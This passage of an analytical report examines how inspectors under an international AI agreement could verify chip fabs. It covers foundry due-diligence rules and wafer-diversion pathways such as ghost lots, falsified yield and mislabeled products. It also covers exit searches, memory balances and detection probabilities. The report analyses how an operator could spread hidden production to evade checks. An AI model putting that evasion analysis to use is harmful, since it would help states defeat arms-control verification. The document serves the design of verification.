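The Bureau of Industry and Security found that contracts can forbid a foundry from analyzing a customer's confidential design files, and that it can be hard to work out how a chip will perform even with the file. An agreement could override the contracts, at least for inspectors. The difficulty of predicting performance matters less if inspectors only need to check that a mask and a file have the same pattern, since that requires no understanding of the chip.

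Someone would still have to understand the design once, because the operator could register the accelerator itself as a phone processor, and every mask would then match its file. Die area, memory contacts and large blocks of repeated arithmetic units should reveal that the label is false. These features would be less useful if the operator claimed the accelerator was a large graphics or networking chip, and inspectors would then need engineers who could judge what the design was for.

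Registration could also expose some front customers. Software could search the register for designs that resemble another company's, and inspectors could add photographs of dies from accelerators on the market. Comparing Sophgo's order with a 910B while TSMC was still delivering wafers might have revealed the match sooner. The search would find nothing if the real owner supplied a new design that had never appeared in a product.

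### Checking the customer

The US foundry due diligence rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025, deals with both false descriptions and front companies. It presumes that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometer process or a more advanced one is a restricted AI chip. The manufacturer can overcome the presumption in three ways, as JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* explains:

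- An approved or authorized designer attests that the chip is below the performance limit.
- The manufacturer packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, and verifies the transistor count of the final product.
- An approved packaging company verifies the transistor count.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, whose authors include a former TSMC lawyer, adds that fabs must complete a vetting form for their design customers and report to the bureau periodically. The rule also lowered the transistor count at which a chip is treated as suspicious from 50 billion to about 30–40 billion, depending on the chip's memory and the year of export.

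The presumption is the part most worth copying, because a list of restricted products lets an operator benefit from any chip that inspectors fail to recognize. Under a presumption, all 342,000 wafers that the reference fab finishes in a year would count as accelerator wafers until the operator showed otherwise. That would be burdensome for phone processors, but inspectors could clear a whole product after examining its masks and dies once.

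The rule is less suitable as a model because it depends on the manufacturer. CSIS notes that fabs are the main collectors of information about their customers and must verify what designers and packaging companies tell them. This can work when the fab fears a billion-dollar penalty from another government. If the operator and its own government are both part of the scheme, the inspectorate itself would have to interview customers and examine their ownership.

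The rule also had a legal weakness. A July letter from the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) points out that the rule relied on a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, to require export licenses worldwide. In May 2025 the US government announced that it would not enforce that regulation. The letter argues that foundries could therefore supply unvetted intermediaries again. *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers* (Nellis, 2026) reports a similar warning from McGuire that front companies could order custom chips. The House Select Committee on China saw an ambiguity that the government should clear up, but wrote that TSMC and other foundries were still following the rule as far as it knew.

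The government replaced the arrangement in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule and leaves some designers fewer ways to overcome the presumption. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the ways affected depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

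According to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), TSMC could previously measure a design's computing power to decide whether it was outside the controls, but must now presume that advanced chips from the affected Chinese designers are restricted. Two people familiar with the matter said TSMC had halted affected orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer obtained a license. TSMC's guidance also calls for closer scrutiny of parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders through intermediaries in Europe, Japan and the United States.

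The change makes it harder to obtain chips by lying about their performance, but enforcement now depends more on knowing who owns the customer. A front company in a country the new restrictions do not cover could still use the older routes if it hid its real parent company. An AI agreement could partly avoid this problem by counting accelerators regardless of who designed or bought them.

Investigating a customer can also take far longer than packaging its chips. The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of diverting finished Nvidia chips, began in 2024, according to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Investigators asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed the next month. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. An inspectorate could not wait that long to learn whether a buyer was genuine. It could instead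 require every buyer of accelerators to show them installed at a declared data center, with matching identities, by a fixed date after delivery.

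## Getting hidden wafers out and turning them into working accelerators

However an operator hides its wafers, it still has to get them out of the fab and have their dies made into accelerators. Inspectors at the exits would be looking for something a person can carry. The operator then needs memory and packaging that few companies can supply.

### What the missile inspectors looked for

The closest precedent for watching a factory's exits is the 1987 missile treaty that Scher and colleagues cite. Its inspection protocol required an agreed perimeter around the plant and one main exit, called the portal, with at most one road and one rail line (U.S. Department of State, *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*). Every vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile or its longest stage had to leave through the portal. The site could have at most two other exits, both with sensors, and aircraft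 could land inside only in an emergency.

The inspectors worked from outside the perimeter. They could weigh and measure any vehicle that left, but had to let it go if it was too small or too light to hold a missile stage. If it was large enough, they could look inside, and the host country had to show that any large container held nothing banned. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) says up to 30 inspectors worked around the clock at each plant until monitoring ended in May 2001.

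Chipmakers might welcome inspectors who stay outside and see nothing of the manufacturing process. However, the size rule would let almost everything through, because hidden wafers take up far less space than a missile stage. The first stage of the Pershing II, an American missile, was 3.68 meters long and about a meter across, or about 3 cubic meters.

### The size of 100 lots

Wafers fill only a small part of the carrier that moves them around a fab. Entegris' *A300 FOUPs* data sheet lists a common 25-wafer carrier as 426 by 355 by 338 millimeters and 8.2 kilograms when loaded. Entegris also sells a flatter shipping box for 25 wafers, measuring 328 by 328 by 111 millimeters. An operator could save even more space by cutting up the wafers and removing only the working dies from the fab.

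| What leaves the fab | One lot | 10 lots | 100 lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production carriers | 51 liters | 0.5 m³ | 5.1 m³ |
| Shipping boxes | 12 liters | 0.12 m³ | 1.2 m³ |
| Loose working dies, without trays | 0.6 liters | 6 liters | 63 liters |

Packed in shipping boxes, the smaller goal amount would fit in a car trunk. The larger one would fit in a small van and take up less than half the space of that missile stage.

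The operator could take out two boxes a week for a year or send all 100 in one van. Suppose inspectors search a random 3% of the people and vehicles that leave. If the boxes go out one at a time, the chance of finding at least one is:

> 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

For ten boxes, inspectors would have to search 26% of departures to have the same chance. But if all the boxes leave in one van, a 3% search rate gives only a 3% chance of finding them. Inspectors should therefore check every vehicle, while random searches may be enough for people on foot.

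The searches would have to find a single box, or ideally a single wafer. The 25 wafers in a box add up to about two centimeters of silicon, which should show up in an X-ray scan of a bag. One wafer lying flat is less than a millimeter thick and would be easier to miss.

An accelerator wafer would be an anomaly at any exit except the shipping dock, where wafers leave legitimately all day. Inspectors at the dock would therefore have to read the mark on every wafer, match it to the ledger and seal each box. At the reference fab, they would do this for about 37 boxes a day.

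### Other ways out

Finished wafers are only part of what leaves a fab. The table is based on the reference fab's ordinary traffic, not on known cases of diversion.

| Route | Ordinary traffic | How hidden wafers could blend in | What the check has to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished-wafer shipments | 37 boxes a day | Extra wafers with copied marks | The mark on every wafer |
| Test wafers sent for reclaiming | Up to 200 wafers a day | Accelerator wafers among used test wafers | The surface of every wafer |
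| Empty boxes returned to wafer suppliers | Up to 41 boxes a day | A full box among the empty ones | The weight, since 25 wafers add about 3 kilograms |
| Scrap and other waste | 49 scrapped wafers a day, plus drums and trash | Whole wafers inside waste containers | Witnessed destruction of scrap, and scans of other waste |
| Machines and parts sent for repair | Irregular | Boxes inside a metal housing | The inside of the machine before staff close the crate |
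| Staff and visitors | Thousands of people a day | A box or loose dies in a bag | The contents of bags |

Returned machines are probably the hardest to check, because thick metal blocks X-rays and some housings are large enough to hold several boxes of wafers. Applying the missile treaty's rule on the burden of proof would help, because the operator would have to show that a crate contained no wafers, and inspectors could refuse to let it leave until they had seen inside.

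If a fab and a packaging plant share a site, hidden wafers can be turned into accelerators without passing an exit. The inspectorate would then have to put a checkpoint between the two buildings or count packaged accelerators as they leave the site.

### What a bare die lacks

An H100 die cannot do useful work without high-bandwidth memory. The packaging plant joins the two on an interposer, a thin layer with dense wiring that carries data between them. TSMC's version of this process, CoWoS, is the most widely used for accelerators. The assembly then goes onto a substrate, a small circuit board that connects it to the rest of the server. After a final test, another company usually builds the accelerators into servers.

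The parts added to a die cost far more than the die itself. Epoch AI estimates that memory accounted for 63% of spending on AI chip components by the end of 2025, and processor dies for only 13–14%. An operator with a stock of hidden dies therefore has about one-seventh, by cost, of the components it needs.

High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging also have few uses outside AI chips. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS capacity in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. An operator can pass off an accelerator wafer as one of many phone-processor wafers, but a buyer of high-bandwidth memory that declares no accelerator production would find its purchases much harder to explain.

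The memory purchase may also give early warning. The packaging plant needs the memory by the time a chip enters CoWoS packaging, which Epoch AI assumes happens six to ten weeks before the chip ships.

### Who makes the missing parts

Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) reports that Samsung had 33% of the revenue in the second quarter of 2026. *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts SK hynix, also South Korean, at 50% and the American company Micron at 18%. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

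The main buyers are also few. Hsiao (2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*) reports that SK hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers. An inspectorate could plausibly audit a list that short.

Packaging is less concentrated than it was. TSMC's CoWoS packaging has been in short supply since 2023, and I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race, Tightening Advanced Packaging* describes customers turning to SPIL, Amkor and Intel. However, Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to TSMC at a comparable scale or yield. China also has large packaging companies, including JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, and Epoch AI considers packaging one of the country's relative strengths.

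Inspectors would learn less from the remaining steps. A handful of firms, mainly in Japan and Taiwan, make most of the large substrates, but they also make substrates for ordinary server processors. Final testing requires the designer's test program and runs on machines that also test other chips. Many contract manufacturers can assemble servers. Once the servers are running, their power use is a better clue. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The smaller goal amount is right at that limit.

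### A balance for 100,000 dies

Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory in five working stacks. For 100,000 dies, the operator would need:

> 100,000 × 5 = 500,000 stacks
>
> 100,000 × 80 = 8 million gigabytes

The market researcher TrendForce forecast that manufacturers would ship more than 30 billion gigabits (3.75 billion gigabytes) of high-bandwidth memory in 2026, according to I-Connect007's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%*. An estimate based on total DRAM capacity gives a similar figure. DRAM is the kind of memory in these stacks, and TrendForce (2025) relayed an estimate of 40 exabytes for the world's total capacity in 2026. TrendForce puts high-bandwidth memory at about 9% of DRAM output, which would be about 3.6 billion gigabytes.

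If 25 H100-size packages fit on one interposer wafer, packaging the 100,000 dies would take 4,000 of these wafers. Epoch AI puts TSMC's capacity at about 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and about 100,000 at the end of 2026, which implies roughly one million over 2026. DIGITIMES forecast 1.3 million worldwide, including similar processes at other companies.

Chinese memory is much scarcer. Epoch AI estimates that two Chinese makers, CXMT and XMC, will supply 23 million gigabytes in 2026, enough for 240,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT accelerators with 96 gigabytes each.

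| Supply in 2026 | Total | Share for 10,000 dies | Share for 100,000 dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| World high-bandwidth memory | 3.75 billion GB | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory for Huawei | 23 million GB | 3.5% | 35% |
| TSMC's CoWoS packaging | About 1 million wafers | 0.04% | 0.4% |

A state that relied on Chinese memory would have trouble hiding the amount needed for the larger goal, and even more trouble if it also used Chinese accelerator designs. The 950DT has about half the processing power of an H100, so matching 100,000 H100s would take nearly 200,000 950DTs. Those would need 19 million gigabytes of memory, or about four-fifths of Huawei's supply from Chinese makers.

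On the world market, the same purchase would be too small to detect. By the rule used earlier for blank wafers, an inspectorate would need to know world shipments to within about 0.06% to notice 8 million gigabytes, and market estimates are far less accurate than that. Customs data are not precise enough either. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports that Bernstein analysts used South Korean export statistics, broken down by region, to estimate Samsung and SK hynix's combined sales of high-bandwidth memory at $16.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $15 per gigabyte, a price Epoch AI calls very conservative, 8 million gigabytes would cost $120 million, or 0.7% of that quarter's sales.

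The inspectorate would therefore have to count individual stacks. For each packaging plant, the ledger would be:

> opening stock + stacks received = stacks in finished accelerators + stacks in failed packages + closing stock

A packaging plant could hide diverted memory by reporting it as lost in failed packages, much as a fab could hide diverted wafers by reporting them as scrap. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's packages succeed. At that rate, 100,000 hidden dies would yield 80,000 accelerators, and even an honest plant would lose one-fifth of its memory. Inspectors would therefore need to collect the failed packages and count the memory stacks in them.

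### Huawei's foreign memory

A company that has dies but too little memory can end up using older memory. According to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), Huawei's Ascend 910C contained an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, alongside TSMC dies that Huawei appears to have obtained through a front customer.

Much of the memory came from a stockpile. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million foreign stacks before US controls took effect, and that about 80% of them went to Huawei. It expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production for that year shows how the company is coping:

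| Source of memory | Huawei accelerators in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lower-bandwidth memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Only about a third of the 750,000 accelerators with high-bandwidth memory use Chinese-made stacks. Without stockpiled and smuggled stacks, Huawei would have to make fewer of these accelerators, no matter how many dies it had.

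The figures come from a model, and Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. Huawei's situation also differs from that of a state under an AI agreement, because US controls keep Huawei from buying the memory openly. Under an agreement, an operator with a declared accelerator business could order millions of stacks legally and divert a few percent.

### Where the second check fails

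A state may have its own memory plants. Koopmanschap and Barten count only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron as producers, and argue that this concentration makes monitoring feasible. Scher and colleagues likewise rely on a concentrated supply chain to track new chips. The output of China's CXMT is still tiny by world standards, but Epoch AI cites estimates that the company will raise its wafer starts for high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month in 2028. By then, Chinese memory could support about a million H100-equivalents a year at Huawei alone, and the larger goal amount would need only about a tenth of that memory.

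Concentration does not help much if the fab and its suppliers belong to the same company. Samsung makes advanced logic chips and high-bandwidth memory, and it packages chips, so it could in principle falsify the records for all three. Inspectors would then need to count stacks at the memory plant, just as they might have to count blank wafers at a supplier under the operator's government.

Memory is also easy to store. A stack is roughly 10 by 11 millimeters and less than a millimeter thick, so the 500,000 stacks needed for 100,000 dies would take up about 40 liters without their trays, less than a single wafer carrier. The Chinese stockpile held 26 times as many stacks. An agreement could require states to declare their memory on the first day, but inspectors would have little chance of finding an undeclared 40-liter store. The age of stored memory is a better safeguard, because old stacks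 may not work with newer accelerators. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's old 16-gigabyte stacks do not fit the 950DT, which needs newer 24-gigabyte stacks.

Smuggling could also supply enough memory. The 80,000 accelerators in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate would need 7.7 million gigabytes of smuggled memory, close to what 100,000 H100 dies require. Epoch AI bases the estimate partly on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. If a memory maker's records stop at a distributor, they do not show who finally received the stacks.

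Chip designers are also looking for ways to use less high-bandwidth memory. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027, Prompting NVIDIA to Lower HBM* (2026) reports that Nvidia is considering shorter stacks for its Rubin Ultra accelerator because supply will remain short even if shipments grow by 50–60% in 2027. If each accelerator needs less memory, one built with a hidden die would leave less memory unaccounted for.

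Huawei's Ascend 950PR probably uses no high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI thinks its memory is closer to the low-power kind found in phones, with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage when a model processes the user's input, where slow memory matters less. The slower memory limits what else the chip can do well, but the 950PR and 950DT share the same processor die, so an operator with hidden dies could use whichever memory it could get. An inspectorate could try to track low-power memory as well, but phone makers buy so much of it that a purchase for hidden chips would again have an innocent explanation.

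## Which checks catch which pathways

The table compares the six diversion pathways with eight checks that an inspectorate could use. Each check catches a pathway, misses it, or is marked "depends" when the result varies with how the operator cheats or how much the inspectors cover. The table assumes that inspectors use their own instruments and watch every exit of the declared site.

| Pathway | Ledger audit | Independent wafer counting | Tool and utility monitoring | Scrap and reject control | Design comparison and die sampling | Exit monitoring | Memory and packaging balance | Staff interviews |
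|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost lots | Defeats | Trips | Trips | Defeats | Defeats | Trips | Depends | Depends |
| After-hours runs | Defeats | Depends | Depends | Defeats | Defeats | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Inflated scrap | Depends | Depends | Depends | Trips | Defeats | Trips | Depends | Depends |
| Split lots | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Trips | Depends | Depends |
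| Falsified yield | Defeats | Defeats | Defeats | Trips | Trips | Defeats | Depends | Depends |
| Mislabeled products | Defeats | Defeats | Depends | Defeats | Depends | Defeats | Depends | Depends |

A ledger audit detects little because the operator writes the ledger and can falsify it. It might reveal inflated scrap if the accelerator scrap rate jumps in one year, or a split lot if a careless operator fails to record what happened to some of the wafers.

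Wafer counting detects ghost lots because their marks match no entry. It finds after-hours production only in rooms and buildings that have readers. If the operator books a wafer as scrap, the count of finished wafers shows no gap, but a reader on the floor might still detect the wafer after its supposed disposal. Dummy wafers with copied marks can hide a split lot.

Tool monitoring is useful because of the exposure counter, since electricity meters are too coarse to detect the amounts tested here. The counter records after-hours work only on scanners that have one. It reveals scrapped or split wafers only if they still had layers to print, and mislabeled products only if the designer registered the masks honestly.

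Die sampling exposes dummies in a split lot, but it doesn't detect missing wafers that the operator never replaced. Comparing designs exposes a false product label but not a front customer. Exit monitoring misses both falsified yield and mislabeled products because the hidden dies leave on declared wafers. It may also miss after-hours wafers if they leave through a connected building with unmonitored exits.

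How well the memory balance detects diversion depends on whether inspectors count individual stacks and whether the operator already has a secret store of memory. The usefulness of interviews depends on how many people know about the diversion.

No single check detects every pathway. The combination that covers the most pathways with the least equipment is mark readers, a locked store for scrap and rejected dies, and cameras that compare finished wafers with registered designs. These three would still miss an undeclared building and a well-disguised front customer.

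### Adding checks together

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, start from the premise that every verification tool is imperfect, so inspectors should combine tools that make up for each other's weaknesses. If the checks are independent, and check *i* has a chance *pᵢ* of detecting a given pathway, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

> P = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

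The symbol Π means the terms are multiplied together. With three checks at 50% each, P = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 87.5%.

Three checks that use the same operator-supplied data may do no better than one. Suppose an inspectorate tests scrap rates and die yields and traces lot family trees, all using data from the fab's execution system. An operator that can rewrite the system consistently will defeat all three, and the combined chance of detection stays at 50%.

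Most real cases would fall between 50% and 87.5%. Say there is a 40% chance that the operator has falsified the shared data well enough to defeat every check. For each check to succeed half the time overall, it must succeed 83% of the time when the data are not well falsified. The combined chance is then:

> 0.6 × (1 − 0.17³) ≈ 60%

The second and third checks add only 10 percentage points. Replacing one of them with a weaker check that uses separate data could help more.

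*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a 2026 US indictment that alleges a scheme of this kind. According to the indictment, three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle AI chips to China. Non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, allegedly stood in for equipment that had already left, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors who counted the servers, read their serial numbers and questioned the people present would have been relying on what the defendants had staged, but switching on a replica would have shown that it didn't work.

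The formula also has to use the right *pᵢ* for each pathway. Suppose, for illustration, that mark readers have a 95% chance of finding ghost lots, exposure counters 80% and exit searches 70%. Together they have a 99.7% chance. The same three checks have no chance of finding falsified yield. An operator that knows which checks are in place will choose the pathway with the lowest combined chance of detection, so that lowest chance is a better measure of the inspectorate than the highest.

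To detect under-reported output, Baker proposes instruments on the machines, scrutiny of purchases and monitoring of the exits. These checks are reasonably independent of one another, but falsified yield defeats all three because the wafers, materials and shipments are exactly as declared. Baker counts at least five layers of defense against large hidden stocks of AI chips and tentatively considers the whole system highly reliable. Some of those layers are meant to detect chips after they reach a data center, and finding dies hidden by falsified yield would depend mostly on them.

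### Spreading 100,000 dies over four pathways

An operator might try to stay below every alarm threshold by using several pathways at once. Suppose it hides 25,000 dies through each of four pathways: ghost lots, inflated scrap, falsified yield and mislabeled products. At 40 working dies per wafer, 25,000 dies take 625 finished wafers, or 658 wafer starts at the reference fab's normal losses.

| Pathway | Discrepancy if it carries all 100,000 dies | Discrepancy if it carries 25,000 | Physical trace it adds |
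|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost lots | 2,632 extra blanks | 658 extra blanks | Unlisted wafers on the floor |
| Inflated scrap | Accelerator scrap rises from 5.0% to 8.3% | It rises to 5.8% | A scrap store 625 wafers short, or 625 substitutes |
| Falsified yield | Die yield falls by 2.2 points | It falls by 0.55 points | Good dies among the rejects, or rejects missing |
| Mislabeled products | Accelerator share falls from 21.1% to 20.3% | It falls to 20.9% | 625 wafers with the wrong pattern |

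Every statistical signal shrinks to a quarter of its size. With scrap bursts of 250 wafers, the surplus of accelerator scrap falls from 3.6 standard deviations to 0.9, too small for anyone to notice. To detect the extra blanks, the inspectorate would need a standard error of about 200 wafers instead of 800.

Combining the weak signals recovers only part of the loss. If inspectors had four independent tests, each showing a deviation of 0.9, the combined deviation would be:

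> (4 × 0.9) / √4 = 1.8 standard deviations

That is half the strength of the original signal, and still below the 3.3 needed for reliable detection.

Random sampling is different. Suppose inspectors sample each pathway heavily enough to have a 95% chance of finding the whole 100,000 dies there, which leaves a 5% chance of missing them. With a quarter as many false items, the chance of missing them all on one pathway rises to the fourth root of 5%, or about 47%. But the operator has to escape on all four:

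> 0.47 × 0.47 × 0.47 × 0.47 ≈ 0.05

The inspectorate's overall chance of detection is still 95%. Spreading the diversion across pathways doesn't help the operator evade random sampling, as long as inspectors sample all four pathways and recognize the false items they pick. If inspectors left one pathway unsampled, the operator would do better to divert everything through it.

Exact counts are even harder to evade, because a scrap store that is 625 wafers short needs an explanation just as much as one that is 2,500 short.

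Some traces can come from more than one pathway. Ghost lots and mislabeled accelerators both use the accelerator masks without appearing among the declared accelerators. On an easily printed layer, where an honest fab would reprint about 380 accelerator wafers a year, the two pathways together would raise the apparent number of reprinted wafers to about 1,700. All 100,000 dies would need 500,000 memory stacks, however the operator obtained the dies.

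Exit searches are less likely to catch the operator because half the dies leave on declared wafers. The other half would fill 50 boxes. If the boxes left one at a time and inspectors searched a random 3% of departures, they would have a 78% chance of finding at least one box, compared with 95% for 100 boxes.

The IAEA deals with a similar choice by using two kinds of measurement. According to Baker, its inspectors take quick, rough measurements of many containers in case a state has taken a lot of material from a few, and sensitive measurements of a random sample in case it has taken a little from many. A fab inspectorate could likewise photograph every finished wafer and retest the dies on a few.

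### When inspectors arrive

Scheduled visits suit work that needs the operator's help, such as counting all the stock at the end of an accounting period, but they are poor at finding anything the operator can move before the inspectors arrive.

Suppose each box of hidden wafers spends one day near the loading dock before it leaves, and inspectors search the area on 12 days a year. If the operator knows the dates, it will avoid them and the inspectors will find nothing. If the dates are random, and the operator moves 100 boxes on 100 different days, the chance that at least one visit coincides with a box is:

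> 1 − (1 − 100/365)¹² ≈ 98%

Random visits have a 28% chance of catching the diversion if ten boxes leave on ten different days, but only about a 3% chance if all the boxes leave on one day, whether there are ten or 100. They therefore work well against slow diversion but poorly against removal in a single van, which only permanent monitoring at the exits is likely to catch.

Advance notice removes much of the benefit of inspections. Baker writes that the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice of inspections under its standard agreements, and two hours or less for some visits under the stronger 1997 protocol. Two hours would be enough to send a few carriers to a connected building. States wanted notice partly because escorts needed time to arrange access, and a fab would have the same problem with visitors to its clean room. Inspectors stationed on the site would not need to give notice before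 starting a check.

The IAEA also uses "mailbox" declarations. A plant reports certain deliveries as they arrive and holds the material for a set time, during which inspectors may visit at random. A fab could submit a daily list of finished wafers and rejected dies, then hold the wafers and dies for two days. An operator hiding production would have to commit to false figures before it knew whether inspectors were coming.

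Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, recommend continuous monitoring as the main form of verification in an AI treaty, with visits to investigate anomalies. They studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. This pattern in treaty design does not prove that remote monitoring works better, but with permanently installed readers, inspectors would not have to decide when to visit a fab.

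Andersson Sundén and colleagues also draw a lesson from challenge inspections, in which one state accuses another and demands access. States have tended not to request them when a great power backed the suspected violator, so they propose that certain anomalies trigger an inspection automatically. A government with an advanced fab is likely to be powerful or to have powerful allies, so an agreement could require a full floor count within hours of finding any unlisted wafer mark, without a vote.

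### Alarms at an honest fab

Every added check also adds false alarms. If each of the eight checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm every month, an honest fab will produce:

> 8 × 12 × 0.05 ≈ 5 false alarms a year

Most alarms may then be false. Suppose one fab in 20 is cheating and the inspectorate uses three independent checks, each with a 50% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm. An honest fab has a 14% chance of setting off at least one. For a fab with at least one alarm, the chance that it is cheating is:

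> (0.05 × 0.875) / (0.05 × 0.875 + 0.95 × 0.14) ≈ 24–25%

If the inspectorate acted only when two of the three checks raised an alarm, this figure would rise to 78%, but the chance of detecting a cheating fab would fall from 87.5% to 50%.

Inspectors would do better to treat the first alarm as a reason to run a more exact check. Baker reports that the IAEA first asks the state for clarification, then may repeat its measurements, sometimes stopping a process line while inspectors recount. In a fab, a mismatch in the exposure counts could lead to a floor count, and an odd yield figure could lead to a retest of rejected dies. The reference fab would lose nearly 1,000 wafer starts for each day it was fully stopped, so inspectors would need permanent readers or a way to recount while the line was running.

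The IAEA can report a state without proving diversion, but Baker finds that it tends to do so only when it has fairly clear evidence of a serious violation. An operator could exploit this political caution by keeping each discrepancy small and offering a plausible excuse for it.

### How many people have to keep quiet

Hidden production also needs accomplices. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a mathematical model of concealment in Britain's National Health Service, offers a simple formula for the chance that they all keep the secret. If each of *m* people independently has a probability *ρ* of exposing it, the secret holds with probability (1 − *ρ*)ᵐ.

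| People who know | Secret holds if each has a 1% chance of exposing it | Secret holds if each has a 3% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 74% |
| 50 | 61% | 22% |
| 300 | 5% | Less than 0.1% |

The percentages for each person are invented, and accomplices in a state-backed scheme would not act independently, because the government would choose loyal people and watch them. Still, the model describes the operator's incentives sensibly. Once a group is large enough to conceal the production, each extra member adds risk and no benefit, so the operator should prefer pathways that need few people.

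Falsified yield and a second set of records are attractive because only a few planners, programmers and test engineers would need to know the truth, while most technicians would be doing their normal jobs. Carrying 100 lots by hand or making a new mask would involve many more people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an interviewee with manufacturing experience who said that many staff would normally learn of a change to an existing chip's masks, because it requires several approvals and physical tests.

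A mixed strategy is harder to keep secret because it involves more people. Suppose each pathway needs 15 people, and another five coordinate the false accounts for the whole operation. One pathway then involves 20 people, and four involve 65. If each person has a 1% chance of exposing the secret, the chance of keeping it falls from 82% with one pathway to 52% with four.

Inspectors could increase the chance that each employee who knows about the diversion reports it. Baker and colleagues propose sending relevant employees on regular visits to a nearby office that the inspectorate controls. If every visit lasted the same time, the operator could not tell who had reported something. The proposal extends to companies in the AI supply chain. TSMC has around 100,000 employees, so visits at a chipmaker that size would have to focus on people such as production planners, database staff and test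 engineers.

Employees may also have useful evidence without knowing about a violation. A technician who mistook a ghost lot for an ordinary one could still notice that a machine's declared output was too low. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees the declarations that concern their own work and asking whether they are correct. Interviews could then expose even a scheme that very few employees knew about.

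Rewards could encourage whistleblowers to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines their information leads to, and reported awards of about $600 million in 2023. Rewards also give people a reason to invent accusations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only when inspectors could confirm the report independently. They also mention asylum for employees of a state-backed fab, to whom it may matter more than money.

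They nevertheless call the effectiveness of whistleblowing and interviews unclear, because it depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. These checks are valuable mainly because they don't rely on the fab's records, so a programmer who wrote a perfectly consistent false database could still reveal it.

### The nuclear record

Baker found no publicly known case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards, the IAEA's standard system for states that have renounced nuclear weapons. The system is about 50 years old and covers dozens of states with nuclear plants. Seven states pursued nuclear weapons while party to the treaty that requires these safeguards.

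Two of them, Iraq and Yugoslavia, planned such a diversion. After invading Kuwait, Iraq meant to take uranium from a safeguarded reactor, but it dropped the plan when bombing destroyed other equipment it needed. Yugoslavia ended its weapons program before reaching that step. Fear of inspectors did not stop Iraq, and Baker does not say that it stopped Yugoslavia.

There were also a few reported diversions of tiny amounts, including in Yugoslavia and South Korea. These amounts were far below the quantity that safeguards are meant to detect, and the cases are more like hiding ten lots than 100.

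States that wanted nuclear weapons mostly built secret plants instead. Baker names four countries where the IAEA investigated what proved to be undeclared facilities: Syria, North Korea, Iran and Iraq. In the first three, the investigation began mainly or entirely with tips from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the UN Security Council gave inspectors exceptional powers after the Gulf War. The IAEA's ordinary procedures did not provide the main lead in any of the four.

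One reading of this record is encouraging for fabs. States avoided declared plants, presumably in part because inspectors were there, and the IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting diversion of the most sensitive material. Measurements can also expose a false declaration, as when the agency's first inspections in North Korea found that the state had processed more plutonium than it had admitted.

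The other reading is that cheats had an easier option, which was to build a secret plant. If a state cannot build a secret fab for advanced chips, it would have more reason to cheat at declared fabs than states had at declared nuclear plants. The nuclear record is therefore weaker evidence of how well inspectors would do against a determined operator inside a declared fab. It does suggest that intelligence agencies would matter, because a ghost lot is missing from the declaration just as a secret reactor is, and inspectors could learn which building to search from an intercepted message or a defector.

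### How the published estimates hold up

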